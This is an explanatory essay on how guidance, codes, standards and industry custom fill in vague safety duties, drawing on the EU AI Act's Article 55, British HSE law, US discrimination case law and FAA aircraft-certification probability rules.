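# How industry practice comes to define what safety regulations require

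## Why safety laws leave their meaning open, and what fills the gap

Safety regulation is the part of the law that requires firms to limit the harm their products and workplaces can do. Much of it consists of open-ended duties, which don't specify exactly what a firm must do. A firm may have to take "appropriate" measures, keep a risk "acceptable", or follow the "state of the art". These terms are too vague to build or inspect against, so the working detail comes from interpretive texts. These are documents below the law itself that set out what a duty requires, such as guidance, codes, technical standards and templates. Regulators write some of them, and industry bodies write many others. Sometimes the detail comes only from a compliance convention, an unwritten way of meeting the duty that firms have come to share although no law prescribes it.

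*Article 55* of the EU AI Act imposes a recent duty of this kind on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. It applies when their models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Paragraph 1 requires these providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

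The definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but paragraph 1 sets no level at which the remaining risk is low enough. Suppose a provider discovers that its model gives a novice some help in making a pathogen, adds a filter that stops nine in ten such requests, and releases the model. It has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but the wording doesn't settle whether it has mitigated it enough. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025 to supply the missing detail, doesn't settle this either. The providers that have signed it write and justify their own criteria for accepting risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

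### Why legislators write this way

Safety laws usually leave their meaning open because the things they regulate change quickly. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which specific rules go out of date before they take effect and vague ones leave companies unsure what counts as compliance. The AI Act's drafters deliberately chose broad rules. European standards bodies would normally have supplied the detail afterwards, but they can take years, and the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so this is close to an insider's account.

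Firms also know more than legislators about their own machinery. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, argues in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that setting goals lets each firm choose the method that suits it, which leaves room for innovation.

Safety laws also stay vague for political reasons, because legislators who cannot agree on a level of risk can often agree on the word "adequate". Late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models underlying AI systems and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then appeared in the final text, although neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed them. Their inclusion looks like a compromise, but this is hard to document because the last round of talks took place in private.

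HSE concedes that goals are harder to apply than prescriptions, because firms and inspectors both have to exercise judgement. A less obvious drawback is that someone other than the lawmaker ends up deciding what the goals require. Abraham (2001), in *The Trouble With Negligence*, explains how this happens in the American law of negligence, where the duty to take "reasonable care" has no content of its own. The judge or jury either creates a norm for the case at hand or borrows an existing one, such as the custom of the trade. Abraham considers created norms much less satisfactory, because they are unpredictable and their legitimacy is questionable. A regulator enforcing an open-ended duty faces the same choice across thousands of firms, and borrowing must look very attractive.

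### Designs, outcomes and processes

Some safety rules leave much less open. A rule can prescribe a design, such as requiring every tug to carry a working radio receiver. An inspector can check compliance by looking, but the rule becomes outdated when something better than the radio comes along. A rule can instead set an outcome, such as a maximum noise level at the operator's ear, and leave the means to the firm. Or it can require a management process. Section 2(3) of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, for example, requires employers to prepare a written safety policy, revise it as often as may be appropriate and bring it to their employees' notice. If that were the Act's only duty, an employer could comply and still run a dangerous factory.

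Article 55(1) mixes outcomes and processes. The cybersecurity duty sets an outcome but describes the required level with an adjective instead of a number. Model evaluation and incident reporting are processes. The duty to "assess and mitigate" risks combines the two, and because assessment is much easier to document than mitigation is to measure, both firms and regulators have a reason to focus on assessment. This can lead to what Lauren Edelman, drawing on US employment law, called legal endogeneity, in which law takes its meaning from the organisations it regulates because courts and regulators adopt those organisations' idea of compliance.

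### How much weight a text can carry

Interpretive texts differ a good deal in what happens to a firm that follows or ignores them.

| Legal weight | What it means for a firm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No formal effect | The firm may ignore the text, though inspectors may refer to it | HSE's ordinary guidance |
| Evidence in court | A judge or jury may consider the text and may disagree with it | Industry standards in US negligence cases |
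| Shifted burden of proof | A firm that departed from the text must show that it complied another way | British Approved Codes of Practice |
| Presumption of conformity | A firm that followed the text counts as compliant until someone shows the contrary | EU harmonised standards |
| Incorporation into law | Departing from the text is itself a breach | Documents that British safety regulations adopt by reference |

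A document's formal weight is a poor guide to its influence in practice, especially at the top of the table. HSE (2024) tells firms that its guidance is not compulsory, but also that those who follow it will "normally be doing enough to comply with the law". A safety manager who can be nearly certain of complying by following the guidance has little reason to devise an alternative and defend it.

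Harmonised standards are technical standards written by a European standards body at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 55(2), a provider that meets such a standard is presumed to conform. Until one exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though a code has weaker status than a standard. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

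Section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows ministers to make regulations that incorporate an outside document by referring to it "as revised or re-issued from time to time". Whoever revises the document then changes what the law requires, without a minister having to make a new regulation.

### A worked example: "so far as is reasonably practicable"

Under section 2(1), the 1974 Act's central duty, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow's claim under the Coal Mines Act 1911. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the 1911 Act required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving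 that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

To prove it, the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble that averting the risk would take. The owner escaped liability only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a firm adopts a measure when the value of the harm prevented exceeds the measure's cost. Under *Edwards* the firm must adopt the measure unless the cost is many times that value, so a guard rail costing £300,000 that prevents £200,000 of harm may still be compulsory.

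HSE gives no figure for how many times the cost may exceed the benefit, but says the permitted disproportion grows with the size of the risk. Its two examples are deliberately easy. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. Most real decisions fall between the two. The test's legal basis is also a little odd because, as the trade magazine SHP points out, *Edwards* was a civil injury claim that predates the 1974 Act, while the Act's own duties are a matter for criminal courts. However, the House of Lords accepted that likelihood could be weighed against cost under the Act itself in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990).

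In practice few people do the calculation. HSE reports that in the great majority of cases its staff decide by comparing the firm's measures with "good practice". *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (HSE, 2003) defines this as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. A firm that wants to do something else must show that the risks will be no greater. Good practice may not be enough for high hazards and new technologies, and the firm must then do the calculation for any further measures it can think of.

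The most formal kind of good practice is the Approved Code of Practice. Parliament meant to replace the older safety statutes gradually with a combination of regulations and approved codes. Under section 16 of the 1974 Act, HSE may approve a code "whether prepared by it or not", so a trade body can write one. Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate and get the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister.

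Section 17 governs what happens to a firm that ignored such a code. Suppose an employer skips a precaution recommended in L8, the approved code on legionella bacteria in water systems, which appears in HSE's *Legal reference*. Skipping it is not in itself an offence. But if HSE prosecutes the employer for breaching a duty that the code covers, the relevant provision of L8 is admissible in evidence. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not follow that provision, the court must take the matter it bears on as proved, unless the employer satisfies the court that it met the duty in some other way. The employer may have to do this years after the event, before a court that has just heard what other employers do.

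Section 17 contains no matching assurance for a firm that did follow the code. HSE itself assures firms that following an approved code is enough on the specific matters the code covers.

### The judge's answer: a whole industry can lag

British inspectors rely on accepted practice. The classic judicial warning against doing so comes from an American shipping case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a morning weather broadcast. The evening broadcast forecast worse weather, but neither crew heard it because the only radios on board were the crews' own, and they were out of order.

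The tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and neither had most of the trade, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. In the opinion, excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but denied that common practice is ever the measure of what is reasonable, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He wrote, "Courts must in the end say what is required." Hand was refusing to show deference, which means accepting someone else's reading of a duty, or a firm's procedures, without examining whether they achieve the law's purpose. Regulators, like courts, can defer in this way.

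Hand added that there was no real custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some didn't, and in such a case the court could find that the careful ones "were right, and the others too slack". So the famous sentence wasn't strictly needed for the result.

The law has never fully adopted Hand's view. *The Questionable Use of Custom in IP* (Rothman, 2007) lists three positions that remain in dispute: following industry custom is a complete defence, no defence, or some evidence of due care. American courts mostly take the third. In 2013 a federal appeals court citing the *T.J. Hooper* case repeated that even formal industry standards are "not dispositive" (quoted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*).

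Hand's critics have a serious argument. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, sets it out before answering it. William Landes and Richard Posner asked why, if a safety device is cheap and benefits the customer, an industry competing for customers would fail to adopt it. They and Richard Epstein also went back to the trial record and found that at least 90% of East Coast tugs did carry radios. (This damages Hand's reasoning more than the verdict: two tugs without working radios would then have fallen below the custom as well.)

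Hemel replies that finding out whether a precaution is worth its cost is itself expensive, and that competitors can copy the answer for free. In Hemel's example, a tug owner without a radio expects to lose 10 to accidents. A radio costs 7 and would reduce that loss to either 1 or 9, with even odds. The expected saving is 5, so the owner sensibly does without. The owner could pay 2 to find out how well the radio works and buy it only if it works well, but that would cost 11 on average (2 for the inquiry, plus an even chance of 8 or 10), compared with 10 for doing nothing. No single owner therefore investigates. Three owners sharing one inquiry would come out ahead, because each would save 1 on average before paying for the inquiry, which costs 2 in total. An industry of perfectly rational firms can lag for this reason alone, and a court judgment that settles the question benefits them all.

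Even Posner, in a 1993 judicial opinion that Hemel quotes, called Hand's principle "obviously sound" where the victims are strangers to the industry. Unlike customers, strangers can't respond to danger from a firm by taking their business elsewhere. Much of what Article 55 counts as systemic risk would fall on people who never bought anything from the provider.

### Why that answer seldom arrives

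A court can correct an industry only if someone brings a case and pursues it to judgment. Hemel places high value on suits that reach judgment and suggests policies that would make settlement less likely, because a settled case produces no finding about the precaution. Many safety duties never reach a private lawsuit. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the general duties in the 1974 Act create no rights in civil proceedings, so an injured worker cannot sue for a breach of them. Under the AI Act, the Commission assesses compliance, and its power to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls began only on 2 August 2026. The difficulty is worse with rare catastrophes, because the accident that would bring the standard before a judge is what the law exists to prevent.

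The regulator's working view therefore prevails, and it can differ sharply from Hand's. Hand treated the few careful operators as proof that the rest were slack. HSE lists this inference among its "fallacies". It says that a high standard adopted by a few employers is not the legal minimum, and that inspectors should not enforce it until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A firm may even drop back from its own higher standard to the accepted one. The policy is reasonable, since firms might hesitate to improve if every improvement could become compulsory for the whole trade, but it lets a lagging industry stay lawful until the regulator acts.

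### What intermediaries do

Much of what the regulator comes to recognise as good practice starts with intermediaries, the bodies between regulator and firm that help decide what counts as compliance. They include standards committees, auditors, evaluators and law firms. Some write the texts that set out good practice, and the sources HSE may recognise include international standards organisations, trade federations, professional institutions and sports governing bodies. Auditors and evaluators check firms against such texts, and in doing so decide what counts as adequate evidence. Law firms use the texts and these decisions to advise employers. Howes Percival, for example, tells them that following official guidance usually ensures compliance, but warns that enforcers often cite the guidance of trade associations such as British Precast, even against firms that aren't members and may have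 had no say in it.

Together, these activities can turn a habit into a legal standard without anyone deciding that they should. If an adviser recommends the same procedure to fifty clients and they all adopt it, it becomes normal practice. HSE may then recognise it as good practice, even if it is unwritten, provided that it is well defined and established in the sector. HSE also says that good practice should remove a hazard at its source where possible and minimise reliance on procedures and protective equipment. A regulator that accepts a practice without applying such conditions is deferring to industry rather than using its knowledge.

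### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any text or convention that spells out what an open-ended duty requires. Who writes it? Who can withhold approval or decline to follow it, and what happens to them if they do? What legal weight does it have? Who can change it?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or an outside body writes a British approved code, and the minister can refuse consent to it. A firm can decline to follow the code, but in a criminal case the burden then shifts to the firm to prove that its own method met the duty. HSE can revise the code with the same consultation and consent that approval required, and can withdraw it on similar terms.

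Changes of this sort attract less notice than a new statute, but they may matter as much to the people the law protects. When HSE redrafted the approved code for the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992, it said it did not intend to change the standard of protection. APIL, an association that campaigns for people with personal injury claims, replied that this was "not entirely correct".

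## US employment discrimination law: how complaint procedures became proof of compliance

American employers' complaint procedures gained legal weight under discrimination statutes that never required them. This happened without anybody's consent, whereas a British approved code needs a minister's consent before courts give it weight. Discrimination is a different sort of harm from the injuries that safety laws aim to prevent, but researchers have followed this case for about three decades and coded more than a thousand court opinions. Comparable measurements are hard to find for any safety law.

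Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't define discrimination or tell employers how to avoid it. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) point out in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that no federal employment discrimination statute explicitly requires a particular policy, office or procedure. An employer could obey part of the law by taking down "men only" notices. It was harder to show that race had played no part in promoting one clerk over another, because motives, unlike procedures, leave few records.

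### Edelman's model, step by step

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, developed the theory of legal endogeneity by tracing how employers' own idea of compliance with US employment discrimination law reached the courts.

The process starts when employers are worried about an ambiguous law. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) argued that the civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Employers responded by giving non-union staff formal grievance procedures, through which an employee can ask for a decision to be reviewed. Union members generally already had such procedures in their contracts. The pressure was strongest on large organisations, those close to the public sphere, and those with a specialised personnel department.

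Nobody had ordered employers to set up complaint procedures, but personnel professionals could present them as a sensible response to an uncertain law. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), a case study of grievance procedures for discrimination complaints, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger called the procedures a "rational myth". Professionals promoted them, employers adopted them to reduce costs and signal compliance, and courts then adjusted their idea of fairness to include them. Once judges shared the professionals' belief in the procedures, recommending them became good legal advice. The spread of such procedures slowed after 1980, when federal pressure on employers eased, but it didn't reverse.

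Managers who handle internal complaints tend to interpret them as management problems. Krieger and colleagues, summarising earlier research, describe how companies turned anti-discrimination policy into "diversity management", in which differences in dress style could count alongside differences in race. Racism and sexism were treated as personality conflicts or failures of communication. Suppose a warehouse worker complains that a supervisor never recommends Black staff for promotion. The personnel office may sincerely conclude that the two don't get on, send both on a course, and record the complaint as investigated and resolved.

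Lawyers reassure employers that compliance structures will protect them, and later argue the same to judges. Most of these judges held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones before joining the bench. Employees' lawyers may also come to believe the argument, and discourage clients who never used the internal complaint procedure from suing. Claims dropped this way don't appear in samples of court opinions. *Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021), a handbook chapter reviewing this research, suggests that intermediaries such as lawyers gain influence as rules become more complex and ambiguous, because they have more opportunity to interpret the law using non-legal ideas.

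### A thousand opinions

The model's claim about judges is the easiest to test, because judges write down their reasons. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested it in *When organizations rule*, using 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took roughly every fiftieth decision, in date order, from about 51,000 by the district (trial) and circuit (appeal) courts. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how each judge had treated 45 kinds of "structure", including anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures, employee handbooks and redundancy plans.

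The researchers counted deference only when a judge used a structure as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, without examining whether it was adequate. A judge who checked even minimally didn't count as deferring, even if the conclusion was wrong. Because this definition is narrow, the figures probably understate how much judges relied on appearances.

Two cases illustrate the distinction. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the appeal court reversed a trial court's finding of race discrimination. It pointed out that the employee hadn't used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless". It also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a reduction in force, without asking why he was the only person dismissed. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the court called the employer's rating system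 adequate but rejected as irrelevant the evidence that the employer had altered the system and significantly underranked the plaintiff on one criterion.

*McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) went the other way. The company had refused to promote a woman because her husband also worked there, citing its rule against nepotism. The court ruled for her after examining the rule and how the company had applied it, which required no expertise in personnel management. It found that the promotion wouldn't have broken the rule, that the company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and that nobody had mentioned it to her until she filed her complaint.

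Deference became more common. It appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. Edelman and colleagues found none in circuit court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. They found it most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's motive.

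For every 100 opinions in the sample, judges deferred to about 40 structures without examining them, examined and approved 22, and examined and rejected 20. They therefore rejected nearly half of the structures they examined. The unexamined ones weren't necessarily as bad, since judges may have looked hardest where the employee's lawyer had brought good evidence. But this failure rate makes it hard to defend treating the mere existence of a policy as a reliable sign of compliance.

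### What deference did to an employee's chances

Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to test whether employees lost more often when judges deferred. Overall, 43% of plaintiffs won at least something. After adjusting for the court, the year, the type of claim and various characteristics of the plaintiff, they found that each structure a judge deferred to cut the plaintiff's odds of winning anything to about a third (the coefficient is −1.10, and e^−1.10 ≈ 0.33). An even chance of winning would fall to about 25%. If the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would have been about 23%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer nearly as much as one found adequate.

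The data don't fit well with the idea that conservative judges cited the policy to justify rulings they already favoured. Adding a measure of each judge's politics left the effect unchanged, and the effect also held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. It was larger for liberal judges, though this difference is less certain than the main effect. On the study's scale, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), deferring to one structure cut the plaintiff's odds by about four-fifths before a judge at −0.5 and by about half before a judge at +0.5. One explanation is that liberal judges are more impressed by anything that looks like due process.

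The researchers also separately analysed 450 opinions in which an employer accused of intentional discrimination had asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. A judge deciding such a request may not draw inferences against the employee, so counting an unexamined policy in the employer's favour breaks the rule. The effect was just as large in these cases. Krieger and colleagues take this as a sign that judges don't notice they are drawing an inference. They also cite experiments by Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in which white people and men judged hypothetical companies with diversity structures to be fair to women and minorities, even when the facts indicated otherwise.

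This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that deference causes employers to win. A judge who thought a claim hopeless might mention the company's policy just to complete the opinion, and Krieger and colleagues concede that they can't observe how judges reason. They reply that the direction of causation doesn't matter much for the theory, because either way the opinion becomes a precedent, and employers learn from it that an ineffective policy will protect them. That seems right, but a harder problem is that the study has no independent measure of who had suffered discrimination. If employers with formal procedures do discriminate less, some of the deferential rulings reached the correct result by bad reasoning.

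### The Supreme Court writes the procedure into the defence

In June 1998 the Supreme Court made complaint procedures a formal part of harassment law in two cases it decided together, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. A lifeguard brought the first case and a saleswoman brought the second, both alleging sexual harassment by supervisors.

Under the rule in these cases, an employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile working environment. If the supervisor also took a tangible step against the employee, such as dismissal or demotion, the employer has no defence. Otherwise, it can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided to prevent or avoid harm. A policy with a complaint procedure is the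 obvious evidence of reasonable care, though the Court didn't require a written policy in every case. Showing that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure will normally satisfy the second requirement.

Deference in the circuit courts had already climbed to almost 30% by the mid-1990s, so the Supreme Court was giving formal status to an inference that many judges were already drawing. Edelman's model predicts this order of events. Judges also deferred more often in cases about intentional discrimination, where no Supreme Court rule told them to consider the structures, than in hostile-environment cases, where the *Faragher* defence applies.

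The Court itself didn't defer to Boca Raton's anti-harassment policy. The city lost because it had failed to circulate the policy among its beach staff and hadn't assured them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when complaining. Lower courts could be far less demanding. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), which Krieger and colleagues discuss, the employer's policy required the plaintiff to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and didn't promise to protect complainants from retaliation. She testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to use it. The court acknowledged the flaws but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

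The plaintiff in *Leopold* had also pointed out that the policy fell short of interpretive guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The court dismissed the guidelines because they weren't binding. Yet the court gave more weight to the employer's policy, which wasn't binding law either and which the employer had drafted without needing anyone's approval.

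### Whether the structures reduced discrimination

Deference would matter less if the structures worked. The most useful evidence Krieger and colleagues cite is a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly of which measures bring more women and minorities into management. Their numbers increased under measures that set tangible goals and held the employer accountable for them, such as a compliance agreement between a federal contractor and the government with targets and a timetable for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minority staff were much more common but had little effect, and some may even have harmed minority groups.

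This is only indirect evidence, because the share of women among managers measures results, which can change for reasons unrelated to discrimination. The finding also does not settle whether complaint procedures in particular work. On that question, Krieger and colleagues mostly offer evidence about how organisations behave: companies appoint equal opportunity officers with no real authority, and their everyday conduct often departs from their formal policies. This does not show that complaint procedures are useless, but judges were relying on them without knowing whether they worked.

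Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) brought the theory together. In her review of it, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Catherine Albiston, who had worked with Edelman on the 2011 study, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reforms could limit endogeneity. The 2006 study suggests that part of the answer is having somebody outside the firm who can hold a structure to a result. Even a complaints office set up purely for show may become effective, because the company has to hire someone to run it and that person may take the job seriously.

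### When the regulator argues back

Edelman's evidence comes largely from courts, which are rather passive. A court examines an employer only when somebody sues, and then relies mostly on what the two sides present. A regulator can visit a firm repeatedly, reject its first answer and tell the whole industry what it got wrong. Sharon Gilad argues in *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) that research in Edelman's tradition practically ignores this activity by regulators.

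Gilad's evidence is a detailed case study of how British financial firms responded to an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the industry's regulator, had a very open-ended rule requiring firms to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". In 2006 the FSA listed six outcomes it wanted for consumers and gave firms until the end of 2008 to demonstrate that they were treating customers fairly.

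*How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) examines the ideas that firms held about their relationship with their customers before the initiative. These ideas could conflict with the regulator's. A bank might say that it obviously treats customers fairly, since its surveys show that they are satisfied. The regulator could answer that a customer may be satisfied with an unsuitable pension until the day it pays out. In Gilad's account, the regulator and the firms' professionals each framed the problem strategically. Their framings sometimes aligned and sometimes clashed, and the outcome tangibly affected how firms put the regulation into practice. Gilad calls this co-construction, since both sides contributed to the meaning and neither simply adopted the other's.

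The case is a counterexample to the claim that regulators always defer. But it covers one initiative by one regulator making a deliberate effort, so it can't show how often regulators avoid deferring. Having a say in what "fairly" means is also different from being treated fairly. Mis-selling scandals across the British industry and large volumes of complaints continued well after the rule came in.

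### Three conditions to look for elsewhere

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, thinks finance fits Edelman's theory well. In *Let's Talk* (2019), Krawiec argues that three factors *Working Law* identifies as encouraging symbolic compliance are especially prominent in financial regulation: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. Besides lobbying while legislators are writing a law, banks and their lawyers get another chance to influence it when someone has to interpret it and put it into effect. Krawiec argues that this can entrench merely symbolic compliance in the law itself.

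Krawiec and Gilad reach different but compatible conclusions about the same industry. The three conditions make it easy for firms to define what a duty requires, but whether they succeed also depends on who reads their documents and how strongly that reader challenges them. The FSA's list of outcomes can be seen as an attempt to remove one of the conditions.

Researchers can look for the same conditions in aviation, nuclear power, product standards and AI. Ambiguity is the easiest to check because it is usually visible in the text of the law, though a precise number can hide it if firms choose how to calculate that number. For intermediaries, the relevant questions are who pays them and whether they have any reason to disappoint a client. For example, a personnel manager who designed a complaint procedure is unlikely to report that employees don't trust it.

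Outcome measures are the hardest of the three to judge, because some numbers only appear to measure outcomes. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 employees and the same harassment policy, but one receives forty complaints a year and the other receives none. The second may have an excellent workplace, or it may have a procedure like the one in *Leopold*, which employees were too frightened to use.

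## Aircraft certification: from "extremely improbable" to one in a billion

Airliner crashes are much harder to overlook than workplace harassment, so aviation has the clear measure of outcomes that US employment law lacks. It also has a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that must approve the design of every new type of American airliner before it carries passengers. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets a long list of standards. One of them, section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), applies to almost every system on board, from the hydraulics to the autopilot.

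Until 2024 this rule was a clear example of an open-ended duty. Manufacturers had to design systems so that any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing was "extremely improbable". Failure conditions that would only make it harder for the aircraft or its crew to cope had to be "improbable". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as losing control of the rudder, and many different faults might cause the same one. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal to rewrite the rule, traces these criteria to 1970. The rule gave no number for either term.

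### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA supplied the numbers in advisory circulars, which describe an acceptable means of compliance, a method the agency will accept while allowing others. It issued the first circular on this rule, *System Design Analysis*, in 1982, twelve years after the rule itself. The better-known revision, AC 25.1309-1A, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), puts the probability of an extremely improbable failure condition at "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion. An improbable failure condition has a probability between that and 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The FAA said these values had already become "commonly-accepted as aids to engineering judgment", so it was partly reporting a convention and partly creating one.

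British regulators had worked out the number for Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current circular (AC 25.1309-1B), sets out their reasoning. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Concorde's systems together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking this properly would have meant adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that there were no more than a hundred such conditions, and gave each an equal share:

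- All systems together: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
- Each catastrophic failure condition: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This calculation starts from the accident rate of the day and is meant to keep new systems from making it worse, which was also the FAA's main purpose in adopting the British approach in 1982. It includes no judgement about how much risk passengers ought to bear. Its weakest step is the assumption of a hundred conditions, because an airliner with 300 could meet the limit on every one and still reach three times the allowed total. The FAA also now interprets "on the order of" as allowing a factor of three for catastrophic failures.

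If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of something not anticipated in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause nine crashes.

Nobody can test for such a number, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers have to calculate it, mostly by multiplying probabilities. Suppose either of two computers can control a system alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both computers failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as a leak that soaks them, the chance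 of losing both is about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

The FAA warns that such calculations supplement engineering judgement, that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also generally rejects designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part and even if it has never failed. In the 1988 circular, the FAA wrote that such experience "can never be enough".

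### Software, pilots and the documents below the circular

The multiplication needs failure rates, and software doesn't have them the way pumps do. In 1988 the FAA conceded that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remain in a program after testing. It referred manufacturers to DO-178A, a standard from RTCA, a private body formerly the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics. The current version is DO-178C.

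DO-178C governs how a company specifies, writes and checks its software, and requires more checking where a malfunction would do more harm. At the top level, for instance, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Following this process gives a company good reason to trust its code, but doesn't show that the code will fail less than once in a billion hours. The industry and the FAA accept the process in place of such evidence.

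SAE International, an engineering association, publishes two related documents. ARP4754 covers the development of complex aircraft systems, and ARP4761 explains safety assessment methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers from manufacturers, suppliers and regulators sit on the committees that write the SAE and RTCA documents.

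These texts carry weight because the FAA recognises them in its circulars. It accepts the SAE methods as valid "when correctly applied" and describes ARP4754 as the industry's standard of practice for complex systems. A manufacturer may propose another approach, but must then persuade the FAA that it works. In the 2024 circular, the agency also asks manufacturers to use the latest version of each industry document, so a committee can change accepted practice by revising a document, without the FAA rewriting the circular.

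The calculations also leave out pilot error. The FAA has said since 1988 that putting a probability on crew error isn't feasible. It instead let manufacturers take credit for the crew's correct response to a failure, provided that the crew could make it in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without jeopardising other safety tasks. The calculation then in effect assumes a pilot who never fails. The conditions matter a great deal, because a failure that would destroy the aircraft if ignored may look fairly mild if the crew reliably corrects it.

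That judgement about severity determines how improbable the failure must be, how deeply the manufacturer must analyse it and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software. The manufacturer makes the judgement first and then seeks the FAA's agreement.

### The Arsenal draft

The 1988 circular had only three categories of severity. The middle one, "major", covered everything from a noticeable increase in the crew's workload to distress so severe that nobody could rely on the crew to do their jobs. The FAA wanted the worse cases to be less likely, but left each manufacturer to agree a figure with the local certification office.

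In 1996 the FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry and other interested parties advise it, to review the rule and the circular alongside their European counterparts. A committee working group wrote a draft replacement circular, dated 10 June 2002, which it named the "Arsenal" version. The draft split the middle category in two.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, 1988 circular | Highest probability per flight hour, Arsenal draft |
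|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew unreliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁵ (counted as "major") | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

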